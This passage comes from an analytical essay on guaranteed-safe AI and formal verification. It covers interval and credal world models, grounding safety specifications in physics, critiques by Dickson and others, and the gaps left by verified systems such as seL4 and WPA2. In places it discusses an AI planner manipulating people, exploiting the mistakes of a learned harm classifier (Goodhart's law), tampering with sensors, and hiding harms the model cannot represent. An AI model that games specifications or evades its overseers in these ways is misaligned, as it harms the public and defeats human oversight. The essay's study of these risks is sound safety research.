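A sound interval can still be too wide to be useful. Across the band from 83 to 90 cm, the probability of an overflow runs from 0 to 1, so the interval contains no information. Splitting the band in half gives intervals of 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. To narrow each interval to a width of 0.01, the engineers need a hundred bands for those 7 cm alone.

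Intervals also discard information about how outcomes are related. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) give an example with five equally likely disturbances. The first moves the system into region 1 or 2, the second into region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. No disturbance is certain to move the system into a particular region, so the probability of reaching each region has a lower bound of zero. The interval model therefore allows the system to avoid both regions 5 and 6, even though the fifth disturbance takes it to one of them a fifth of the time. They propose a "set-valued" model that assigns a probability of one fifth to each pair of regions and leaves open only how that probability is divided between the two. They prove that for the same regions and disturbances, its bounds are never looser than those of the interval model.

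They compared the two on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The gap in this table is the average difference between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, and the time is how long the program took to find a controller and compute its bounds.

| Abstract states | Interval model: gap | Interval model: minutes | Set-valued model: gap | Set-valued model: minutes |
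|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.7 |
| 2,026 | 0.064 | 2.2 | 0.033 | 1.6 |
| 3,601 | 0.064 | 7.9 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 5,626 | 0.048 | 16.9 | 0.020 | 4.5 |

Using six times as many states in the interval model reduced the gap by about two thirds but took 27 times as long. The set-valued model clearly offers a better trade-off between gap and computation time here, but it also needs more time for each improvement.

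The number of abstract states grows rapidly with the number of quantities in the model. In a test on room temperatures, Gracia and Lahijanian used 145 states for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. These numbers fit twelve temperature bands per room, plus a single state for everything out of range. At that rate, ten rooms would need about 62 billion states, and a model of a town would have to cover many more than ten households. For a robot with three state variables, the coarsest interval model guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.048, though the controller succeeded in 87 per cent of simulated runs.

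*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) describes a related method for systems with random delays in which narrower intervals can increase the error. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the error vanishes as the interval widths shrink to zero.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple (2023) discusses this trade-off with a reader who doubted that anyone could verify so large a model. He agrees that tighter bounds take more computing time and does not expect existing methods to scale well, so he wants powerful AI to help search for proofs. But a bound can be sound without being tight. If it is too loose, the policy is never released, a failure he calls "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI's runaway growth).

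### Credal sets and human choices

The set $\Gamma_{s,a}$ is a credal set. davidad describes credal sets as an extension of probability theory that represents uncertainty with ranges, as interval arithmetic does. The sets he has in mind are convex, so every weighted mixture of two distributions in a set is also in the set. He notes that mathematicians have rediscovered the idea many times under different names, including "imprecise probability". His programme at ARIA recruited specialists in that field to help design its modelling language.

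Suppose an alarm sounds when the tank is nearly full, and a flood follows only if the operator ignores it, with probability 0.2. An engineer who is sure that operators ignore one alarm in ten calculates a flood risk of 0.02. If the engineer can say only that they ignore between 5 and 30 per cent of alarms, the model has a credal set, and the worst-case risk is 0.06. If the engineer makes no claim about how often they respond, the worst-case risk is 0.2.

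The last option is *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists the possible choices without assigning them probabilities. This gives the same worst-case risk as the credal set of all distributions over those choices, because the risk of a mixture is an average of the risks of its parts, and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues favour nondeterminism for human behaviour because it keeps the model readable. *A list of core AI safety problems* adds another reason. In its plan, a planner loses points if its policy moves the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. A planner with a precise model of people might then try to control them to keep the world on the predicted course. If the model instead allows people a very wide range of reactions, almost any interference could provoke one that leads far from that course, so the planner gets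 its best worst-case score by leaving people alone.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. A reader objected that nearly everything an AI does will indirectly affect people, and asked how the penalty could permit useful work and still forbid propaganda. That depends on how one measures distance from the original course, which the post does not define. Dalrymple also concedes that someone could misuse the system by replacing the open-ended treatment of people with a detailed model of how they respond to language.

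Nondeterminism also has a limit, because somebody has to list the choices. If the model allows the operator to respond to the alarm or ignore it, a proof covers both cases but not an operator who opens the wrong valve.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mistakes in the model. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the model is right at every step with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Multiplying the probabilities this way requires the limit $\epsilon$ to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far.

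Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of $10^{-4}$ gives a bound of about 0.905, and $10^{-6}$ gives about 0.999. The waterworks specification allows one chance in a million over 30 days, in which a controller that acts once a minute takes 43,200 steps. Model error alone could reach that limit unless $\epsilon$ were below about $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. This reduces $n$ for each approval, but the risk still accumulates over renewals.

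So where would such an $\epsilon$ come from? The best candidate is data. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn an interval model of a system whose equations nobody has supplied. Their method has four main steps:

1. Divide the range of possible states into regions, and record many transitions, each with a starting state, a control input and the next state.
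2. Draw a box around each recorded next state, large enough to contain every state the system could have reached from elsewhere in the starting region under the same random disturbance. The size of the box depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the starting state can change the result.
3. For each target region, count the boxes that lie wholly inside it and the boxes that touch it.
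4. Convert the two counts into lower and upper bounds on the probability of the transition, using a standard confidence interval for proportions.

Nazeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car in a maze, with 200 million recorded transitions and 144 regions. With at least 95 per cent confidence, all the intervals are correct simultaneously. The guarantee was vacuous when they drew the boxes for whole regions, but they obtained useful bounds by dividing each region into nine cells. That model took about 72 minutes to build. The boxes make the method cautious. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which also builds interval models from samples, notes that drawing them can add transitions that never occurred in the data.

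The precision is still far from what the waterworks would need. With 121 control settings, the car experiment has roughly 1,275 transitions for each combination of cell and setting. At the confidence level the researchers chose, an event that never occurs in 1,275 trials still gets an upper bound of about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about ten thousand times as much data. The researchers also drew starting states evenly from the whole range, which is easy in a simulation but impossible with a live water supply, because some of those states would poison people.

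The method also assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next and follow a fixed distribution. The researchers must know an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and exactly which states count as unsafe. The schema defines the unsafe states, so the data can't reveal an error in that definition.

Nor is the 95 per cent confidence an $\epsilon$. If the data happened to mislead, the model is wrong throughout the run, not just at an occasional step. A missing kind is a standing fault of the same sort. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has such a fault, and suppose that the guarantee is worthless if it does. The bound is then

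$$(1-q)(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.05, the guarantee cannot exceed 0.95, however small $\epsilon$ is. Nazeri and colleagues used sampling to quantify the chance of misleading data, but sampling gives no comparable figure for the chance that a schema omits something harmful.

### Whether more models can cover a missing kind

If nobody fully trusts a single model, it seems natural to require safety under a large set of them. A reader of the Open Agency Architecture post explained davidad's plan this way, without endorsing it. People write a model with several levels of description, and the designers interpret it as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". A policy must then be safe under every model in the set. The hope is that if a hostile AI proposes a plan with hidden harms, at least one model will represent those harms, and the plan will fail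 the safety requirement.

A wider set of models protects against errors in the dynamics, such as a wrong estimate of how fast lead dissolves. But in the formal definition every world model is a function on the same set of states $S$, so models can differ in the probability they assign to a state but not in what a state records. If $S$ has no place for the toxic by-product X from the waterworks example, then X is absent from every model over $S$ and from every mixture of them. Engineers could build a larger $S$ by pooling several rival schemas. This would cover any kind of thing that somebody had proposed, provided the engineers also extended the specification to it.

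A sound abstraction can nevertheless cover some causes that nobody has listed. Write the full state of the world as a pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the part the model records and $u$ is everything else. Suppose that the model $m$ satisfies

$$P(\text{next } s \mid s, u, a) \in m(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s, u \text{ and } a.$$

Any bound proved for the listed part then holds in reality, whatever $u$ contains. If X corrodes pipes and releases lead, the proof covers the extra lead as long as the model allows for enough of it, even if the engineers don't know that X exists. But no choice of $m$ can limit the poisonous effect of X itself, because that effect depends directly on $u$.

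The condition "for every $u$" is also hard to establish. One way is to prove it from a more detailed model that describes $u$, as Gracia and Lahijanian do, starting from a known equation and a known distribution of disturbances. But even a model of fundamental physics has a schema, and the proof can't cover what that schema omits. The alternative is to rely on data, which reflect only the values that $u$ took during collection. An AI that searches for better ways to treat water may well try doses or chemicals that no operator has used, and $u$ will then take values outside the data.

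Defenders of the approach can reply that the model should include a catch-all disturbance for causes nobody has thought of. In the tank, this works well if the disturbance is small. If unlisted causes can add as much as 5 cm per step, the controller has to stop pumping at 78 cm instead of 83, and the engineers don't have to decide whether the extra water would come from rain or a burst pipe. But if they allow for more than 70 cm per step, the tank may overflow from any normal level even with the pump off, and the verifier can no longer approve a controller that lets the tank leave its low state.

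Suppose the model has a catch-all under which, with probability $\eta$ at each step, anything may happen. In the worst case, whatever happens is always a disaster, so no policy can guarantee avoiding disaster over $n$ steps with probability greater than $(1-\eta)^n$. This is the earlier bound for model error with $\eta$ in place of $\epsilon$, and the engineers still have to find the value of $\eta$.

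Working systems already contain limited catch-alls. Nazeri and colleagues use one abstract state for every position outside the region they model, and Gracia and Lahijanian group all extreme disturbances into a single cell. Both cover unusual values of quantities already in the model, such as the position of a car that leaves the modeled region, but not quantities the model lacks, such as the position of a child who enters it.

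To cover X, the engineers would have to add "unlisted harm" to both the specification and the model and assign it a probability, as they did for unlisted contaminants in the open-universe model. Using the same probability for every policy would only lower every guarantee. They could instead make the assumed risk grow as a policy departs from established practice, for instance when a dose falls outside the range that operators have used for decades. This would offer some protection against compounds nobody has named, because familiar doses have a safety record. But the AI would lose much of its freedom to find better treatments, and finding them may be the reason for using it.

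davidad expects that if any hypothesis behind his plan is false, the failure will be detectable before deployment and the result will be a flop. That is right about loose bounds, since the verifier rejects policies it can't prove safe. A missing kind has the opposite effect. It removes a danger from the calculation and so makes a proof easier to find, and the policy may go into service.

### What a dangerous AI would imply about models

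Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI capable of dangerous plans must operate in a predictable world, which is a good answer to the claim that chaos rules out accurate models. But the proposals need models that people can read, and an AI's knowledge might be spread over billions of numerical weights that no auditor can interpret. The AI's success would then be evidence that an accurate black-box simulator is possible, which is only Level 1 on the paper's scale. The gap between accurate and readable models is likely to be widest for human behaviour, which matters because a dangerous plan would probably involve deceiving or persuading people. davidad himself calls his Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis "more speculative" than the claim that planning with a learned model can work well.

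A planner and a verifier also need different kinds of knowledge. The planner can choose a plan that relies on the most predictable parts of the world and correct its course along the way, but the verifier must account for everything a policy might lead to. However, the verifier can work with loose bounds where the planner needs fairly precise predictions, and it can reject any policy that is hard to analyse. How much these advantages help depends on whether the remaining policies are still useful.

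The argument also applies only to harm that the AI causes by planning. An AI that raises a dose and unknowingly produces X doesn't need an accurate model of the chemistry, so its ability to poison the town is not evidence that anyone could have written such a model.

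## Whether grounding terms in physics gives them a fixed meaning

A chemist can describe any compound that a treatment plant might produce, even one that nobody has named, as an arrangement of atoms. Engineers who worry that a schema lacks some kinds of thing could therefore build it up from physics and chemistry, whose basic kinds are more or less settled. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes that AI systems of roughly human ability formalise scientific models, "from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics", along with the *bridge relations* between them, which formally link high-level terms to the lower-level states that realise them. People could then write specifications in a high-level language, with each term ultimately defined in terms of physics.

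Dalrymple chooses physics as the base because physical phenomena will probably stay the same even if powerful AI changes the world dramatically, and because scientific explanations of them are compact enough for people to understand. The specification only has to rule out catastrophes, not capture everything people value, but he thinks even this is hard, mainly because someone has to connect human concepts to the causal mechanisms through which an AI can act.

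In a comment on davidad's post, a reader restated the Open Agency Architecture with an example. After a "herculean effort", people have a model whose levels run from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top. They then ask for a policy that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, with no other high-level effect. Physics doesn't determine how alike two cells must be to count as identical, and "no other high-level effect" covers only effects that the top level has terms for.

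### From a nitrate ion to a poisoned child

Suppose the overseers of the waterworks want to forbid what they actually fear, which is a person exposed to a toxic dose. Nitrate is a good test because its chemistry is well understood. Bacteria in the body turn some of it into nitrite, which converts haemoglobin into methaemoglobin, a form that can't carry oxygen. Babies fed on formula made with tap water are most at risk. A bridge relation might read

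$$\text{ToxicDose}(p,t) \;\leftrightarrow\; M(p,t) > \theta,$$

where $M(p,t)$ is the share of person $p$'s haemoglobin that is in the useless form at time $t$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The table follows the term from the ion up to the person.

| Term | What physics and chemistry settle | What people must measure or stipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | One nitrogen atom, three oxygen atoms, one negative charge | Nothing |
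| Concentration | The number of ions in a given volume | Which water, and over what period to average |
| Exposure | How much nitrate enters the body | Whether to count a day's intake or a lifetime's |
| Damage to haemoglobin | Which reactions can occur | The stomach acidity, bacteria and enzymes of actual people |
| Toxic | How much oxygen the blood can carry | The threshold $\theta$ |
| Person | Where the atoms are | Whether, for example, a fetus counts |

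The row on haemoglobin contains facts about human cells that physical law doesn't supply, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. More data would help there, but no amount would settle the last two rows. Healthy adults have about 1 per cent methaemoglobin, and the skin turns bluish somewhere above 10 per cent. Whether $\theta$ should be 3 per cent or 8 per cent depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this sort of difficulty elsewhere, when they call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed edge cases.

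Proving that the model is a sound abstraction of physics does not help either, because the proof takes the relation between detailed and abstract states as given. If engineers set $\theta$ at 60 per cent, a level at which a patient is close to death, they can still build a sound model and prove policies safe in it.

Scientists can test bridge relations between two sciences more directly. In a dilute gas, for instance, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space is $\tfrac{3}{2}k_BT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and a measurement could refute this. But the relation fails for electrons in a metal at room temperature, which have far more kinetic energy than the formula gives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, because computing everything from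 elementary particles would take an enormous amount of computation. Anyone building such a stack needs to specify the conditions under which each link between models holds.

People have to stipulate less when a term stays close to physics. *Open questions in physical AI safety* uses "action safety" for requirements such as a robot not colliding with things or exceeding a safe force, and finds that existing methods handle them well. People still have to choose the force limit, but they don't have to define what counts as a person. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalise the safety of a self-driving car as a whole even if they can't formalise what it means for its vision system to classify an object correctly.

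### Learning a concept from examples

Overseers who can't write a definition could supply examples instead. The position paper rates specifications on their own scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 4 the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks stand for certain human concepts and bind them to physical states. For the waterworks it might be

$$\forall p{:}\text{Person}\;\; \forall t{:}\text{Day}\;\; N_w(x_{p,t}) < 0.5,$$

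where $x_{p,t}$ is the world model's description of a person's body on a given day and $N_w$ is a network with weights $w$. Doctors label thousands of cases as poisoned or not, and training adjusts the weights until the network agrees with them. The network can take many symptoms into account at once, and nobody has to choose a threshold for each.

An auditor can read the quantifiers in this formula, but the meaning of "poisoned" now depends on what may be millions of weights. She can test the network on new cases, and if it makes no mistakes in 10,000, she can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.03 per cent, provided that future cases resemble the test cases. They may not, because a planner searches for cheap policies that the network accepts and so tends to find its mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this danger as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops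 being reliable once someone optimises for it. They also point out that most sources of data can't determine a person's reward function uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. A learned concept has much the same problem, since two networks can give the same answers on every labelled case and different answers elsewhere.

A written definition is still subject to Goodhart's law. Doctors treat nitrite poisoning with methylene blue, a dye that helps turn methaemoglobin back into haemoglobin. A planner that only has to keep $M$ below $\theta$ might let nitrate rise and add the dye to the water, even though the dye is dangerous to people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency. An auditor can at least see that the definition mentions only haemoglobin, whereas she couldn't tell by reading $N_w$ whether the dye would make its output wrong.

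This is a serious drawback for a proposal that relies on human audit, and the paper ranks specifications one level higher if people have audited every part. The world model raises the same question, because someone has to group its detailed states into abstract ones. In the comments on his list, Dalrymple expects machines to learn most or all of these groupings. The groupings could still be readable, since a machine can learn either a short list of thresholds or a large network, but the designers would have to require readability.

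### From sensors to entities

A utility has to infer the state of the world from instruments, since it doesn't measure the haemoglobin of everyone in a town. Software that makes this inference is called a *state estimator*. In the Open Agency Architecture, the top-level policy uses a high-level description of the world, which a large ensemble of state estimators keeps up to date.

A standard estimator stores a probability $b_t(s)$ for each possible state $s$. After the AI takes action $a_t$ and a new reading $o_{t+1}$ arrives, it computes

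$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the next state from the world model, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using the reading. That factor is also a bridge relation between the state of the water and the behaviour of an instrument. One common type of nitrate probe measures a voltage, which software converts into a concentration. The voltage also responds to chloride, so if road salt washes into the reservoir, the figure in the database under "nitrate" will partly reflect salt, even though the definition of nitrate is exact.

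Additional sensors help only if they fail independently. Suppose that nitrate exceeds the limit on 1 per cent of days, and that a sensor raises an alarm on 95 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the others. After one alarm, the probability that nitrate is over the limit is 0.16. If two independent sensors both raise an alarm, it is 0.78. But if the same salt affects both sensors in the same way, it stays at 0.16. Engineers who don't know how often the sensors fail together can use a credal set and report a range from about 0.16 to 0.78. davidad proposes to combine sensors this cautiously, and expects it to make collusion by tampering harder.

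In a footnote he adds that model-checking against the whole world model already rules out physical tampering with sensors. This holds only for tampering that the model can represent. He also draws a fixed boundary between the AI and the world, with "bridge rules" that define which physical events count as the AI's observations. A theory that treated the AI as part of the physical world would be harder to compute, and he thinks it would be less suitable for a conservative safety system. So here too, the designers stipulate the link between physical events and observations, which physics doesn't provide.

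### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon be able to ground the important terms in physics, because a mathematical proof applies to symbols and the models that connect symbols to the world are rough. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, perhaps the most advanced simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes of a single, specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. Simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for one year would take about $10^{18}$ times as much computation, even if every cell were that simple.

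Data on the initial conditions would also be hard to get. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He complains that initial conditions appear only in a footnote of the position paper, with no solution offered. This is slightly unfair, since the footnote includes a recommendation to use cautious inference from data, but it has no method for doing so.

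*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a sound abstraction needs neither this much precision nor complete initial conditions. For viruses, Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation than Dickson's. It would pair every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

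This largely answers the complaint about computing power. But it replaces "harms a human" with "enters a human cell", and biologists have to get that substitution right. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so influenza might be classed as safe if the model represented surface proteins without their sugars. Some snake venoms contain proteins that paralyse muscles without entering cells, by blocking receptors on the outside, and a DNA synthesiser can make the genes for these proteins. A virus that destroys wheat can starve people without infecting anyone.

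Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, avoids the biology in a comment under Ammann's post. He proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences and that engineers prove the synthesiser makes nothing else. A commenter under Dickson's post accuses him of attacking a straw man, since the paper's claim is about machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The paper does make that claim, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage about keeping the risk of harmful applications below a bound. Omohundro's version is much more feasible because a DNA sequence is a string of four chemical letters with exact meanings. But it defines "safe" as "on the board's list", so the proof doesn't show that the board was right to permit those sequences.

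Dickson also reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe rightly corrects him, since a specification can set a probability of harm above zero. Another of Dickson's objections is harder to dismiss. Even if a proof about a synthesiser is valid, a buyer needs a way to know that it describes the machine on the bench, so the name of a single machine needs grounding as much as the word "toxic" does. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but grants that one must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

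Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape but declined to be a co-author, was not persuaded. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he had said that one such proposal would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, he dismisses the claim that anyone can build sound models tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. He also objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann does limit her claims to domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids, and excludes chatbots. A water supply would qualify, at least for its pipes and chemistry.

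Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. The argument rests partly on a result that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems. As a defender of formal verification wrote under Dickson's post, they can also design a system so that its safety is easy to verify.

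Nearly all of this dispute is about how accurate a model can be. Even if Dickson's impossible simulation ran perfectly and gave the final position of every atom in a child who drank the water, someone would still have to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a poisoned child.

The gap is widest for harm to the mind. A reader of Dalrymple's list asked how a specification could forbid AI propaganda that drives people insane, since one can't recognise it without knowing which arguments are good. Dalrymple answered that people make such normative judgements while drafting the specification, and that the planner's arguments then concern only facts. This leaves the drafters to define the harm. Under Ammann's post, a commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than $N$ bits. A bit is as precisely defined as a nitrate ion, but the commenter admitted that nobody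 knows a good value for $N$.

### What stays the same when the world changes

Dalrymple's claim that physical phenomena are robust is convincing for the bottom of the table, since a nitrate ion will be the same thing in a hundred years whatever AI does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, noting for example that quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. They would have the specification forbid the AI to leave those domains.

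However, the accepted relation between the ion and the harm can change. Some epidemiologists suspect that drinking water within the legal limit for nitrate raises the risk of bowel cancer over many years. If they are right, "$M > \theta$" omits this harm, and the engineers will have to add it. A specification can also use a stable term for the wrong quantity. "Chromium" will always refer to atoms with 24 protons, but one chemical form of chromium is far more toxic than another, and a limit on the total doesn't distinguish between them.

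AI could also alter the relation by changing people, without any change in physical law. Suppose it develops a gene therapy that makes haemoglobin resistant to nitrite. In people who have had the treatment, $M$ would stay low however much nitrate they drank, and the old definition would count them as safe even if the nitrate harmed them in other ways.

A common physical vocabulary does make it easier to see how a definition has changed. If the old and new definitions of a toxic dose pick out sets of physical states $B_{\text{old}}$ and $B_{\text{new}}$, a program can search for states that belong to one set and not the other. It might find an adult whose haemoglobin is normal after thirty years of drinking slightly contaminated water. The overseers would then have to decide whether they had meant to forbid this case.

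## What verified systems have left out of their models, and how monitors catch it

Engineers were proving software correct relative to explicit models long before anyone proposed doing the same for powerful AI. Their models describe much simpler things than a poisoned child, such as a computer's memory or the messages that pass between servers. Outsiders have tested some of these systems hard, and others have been in use for years, so we can compare what the engineers proved with how the systems behaved.

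### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages are lost and machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs. Two, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of the same data on several servers and should look to a client like a single machine. Chapar provides the weaker guarantee that no client sees an effect before its cause. The researchers read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols.

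They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols the developers had verified. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs clearly worked. Two of the bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. The other eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the proved part of the system to the network and the disk. Each proof assumed that the shim behaved in a certain way, and the table shows where the shim behaved differently.

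| What the proof took for granted | What could happen | Bugs | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message arrives whole and exactly once | Messages arrived in pieces, twice or not at all | 3 | Wrong dynamics |
| The server reads each request as the client meant it | It misread some requests | 1 | Wrong dynamics |
| Disk operations either succeed completely or change nothing, and a file that won't open doesn't exist | A crash left a file half written, or a passing error hid a file | 3 | Wrong dynamics |
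| No message is too large | Large messages crashed a server or blocked its replies | 2 | Wrong dynamics |
| Nothing about working memory | The memory ran out | 1 | Missing entity |
| Nothing about a buffer inside a software library | Remains of a failed message went out with the next one | 1 | Missing entity |

The classification in the last column isn't Fonseca and colleagues', and a row or two could be disputed. *Wrong dynamics* means that the model has a term for something but misdescribes how it behaves, and *missing entity* means that the schema has no term for it.

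Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The memory bug was perhaps the worst of these. If one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, its attempt to catch up could crash the server in charge, and then the others in turn.

The specification bugs did no immediate harm, but they weakened the guarantees the proofs gave. IronFleet contains code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. When they reported this, the developers replied that they did not understand the proved property to include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Authors and readers had understood the same technical word differently, as the utility and its auditor did with "that household's water".

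IronFleet had no shim bugs. It had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet, an assumption that failed in Verdi. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that mainly tests the interfaces between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and they already knew which bugs the toolkit had to find.

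### A kernel without a clock

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that the code does what a formal specification requires, and that programs can't read or alter each other's data without permission. The proof of secrecy compares two runs that start from the same state, except for a secret that one program holds. If a second program observes exactly the same things in both runs, it has learned nothing about the secret.

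But "the same things" covers only what the model records, and *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says the model "has no concept of time". Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, so one program's activity can change how long another program's work takes. Two runs can therefore be identical in the model but take different amounts of time, and that difference can reveal information about the secret.

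The developers knew this. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the secrecy proof assumes a model that captures all relevant channels of information, then adds, "We know this not to be the case." They had written the assumption down, as guaranteed-safe proposals require, but closing the gap has been slow.

A first step, in 2019, was a set of mechanisms called *time protection*. The kernel divides the larger caches between groups of programs. It clears the smaller ones whenever the processor switches from one group to another, then waits until a fixed time so that the duration of the clearing reveals nothing. The exact sequence of memory accesses depends on details that chip makers leave unspecified, so Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, instead used a set of "touched addresses", which contains every memory location that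 a program might use. If this set stays within the program's own share of memory, their argument covers all possible sequences of accesses inside it. Much as with the sound abstractions of the water tank, the set must leave out no possible access, but it doesn't have to predict which ones will occur.

Buckley and colleagues also point out that if a specification lets a function return any integer, a program that returns a secret number satisfies it. An abstraction can thus preserve the guarantee that a system never reaches a bad state without preserving secrecy, because secrecy is a relation between two runs. Dalrymple's sample specification for AI also compares two runs, one with the AI in control and one without. Verifying it would require care with the choices that the model leaves open in each run.

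The existing proofs, which come to well over a million lines, then have to be updated to account for the new term. The 2023 work covers a single processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate. Its theorem assumes that the model tracks touched addresses correctly and that the hardware offers the necessary controls. The mainstream chips in the original study lacked those controls, but *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that an experimental open-source platform now has them. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), the proof was still under way in September 2026, although a change of approach had removed the main cause of breakage in the older proofs. Adding one missing thing to one of the most carefully studied models in computing has so far taken more than seven years, even though everyone involved knew from the start what was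 missing.

Sison describes a second gap at the other end of the system. seL4's developers have proved that the kernel matches its formal specification, but nobody has proved that this specification delivers everything programmers would expect from the English reference manual. Researchers who verified a program that runs on seL4 assumed that it did. The hard cases are requests that return only after some other program has acted, and Sison knows of no earlier kernel project that proved such properties for them. His account mentions no failures caused by this gap, and he expects to prove the first few cases soon.

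### Two sound proofs about Wi-Fi

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that for more than a decade, the only known attack on its procedure for connecting a device to a network was guessing the password. A 2005 analysis proved that the *handshake*, the opening exchange between a device and an access point, produces a secret key. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a device never uses the same number twice with the same key. Devices met this condition by counting their packets.

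In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that a device could install the same key a second time, which reset the counter. Numbers then repeated, and an attacker could decrypt traffic. Both theorems remained true, because the key was still secret and the encryption theorem did not cover repeated numbers.

*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the vulnerability to experts having studied the handshake and the encryption separately, with apparently nobody looking closely at the two together. The analysis of the handshake left out the packet counter and the analysis of the encryption left out the handshake, so neither captured that installing a key resets the counter. This is a fault in the schema, even though each component appeared in somebody's model.

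The post argues that such protocols are close to the limit of what people can reason about, and calls for machines to help. A commenter replied that a combined proof would have been easy and would have exposed the flaw, if the standards body had required one. Later work partly supports both views, as researchers modelled the two parts together and used an automated tool to reproduce the flaw and check which patches prevent it. A world model assembled from modules, such as one for a town's water pipes and one for its water chemistry, carries the same risk, because each module can be accurate alone while the combination omits an effect of one on the other.

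### The helicopter and the red team

The best evidence on the other side comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, and a red team attacked them. Ammann notes in the 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme thesis that the components held up under sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. This test was harder than ordinary use because skilled attackers look for what a model leaves out.

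In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple writes that HACMS has demonstrated that an "unhackable software isolation environment" is possible, and he wants developers to build one before they train any model large enough to cause a serious accident. "Unhackable" is too strong for a kernel whose secrecy proof leaves out timing, though his plan addresses timing channels separately, with tightly controlled inputs and, if necessary, cryptographic methods. HACMS is still good evidence that a proof can stop the attacks its model covers, and that for some machines these include most of what a capable attacker will try.

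It is weaker evidence about a water supply, because a kernel's developers decide what its memory contains and can list every operation that a program may request. Nobody has such a list for a reservoir. Ammann adds that the effort needed to prove a system correct has grown steeply with the system's size, though she hopes AI will change this.

### Deriving a monitor from a model

In each of these cases, the proved part worked and the problem came from an assumption the proof relied on. This is a reason to keep checking the assumptions after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a *run-time monitor*, a program that runs while the AI is in control and looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate.

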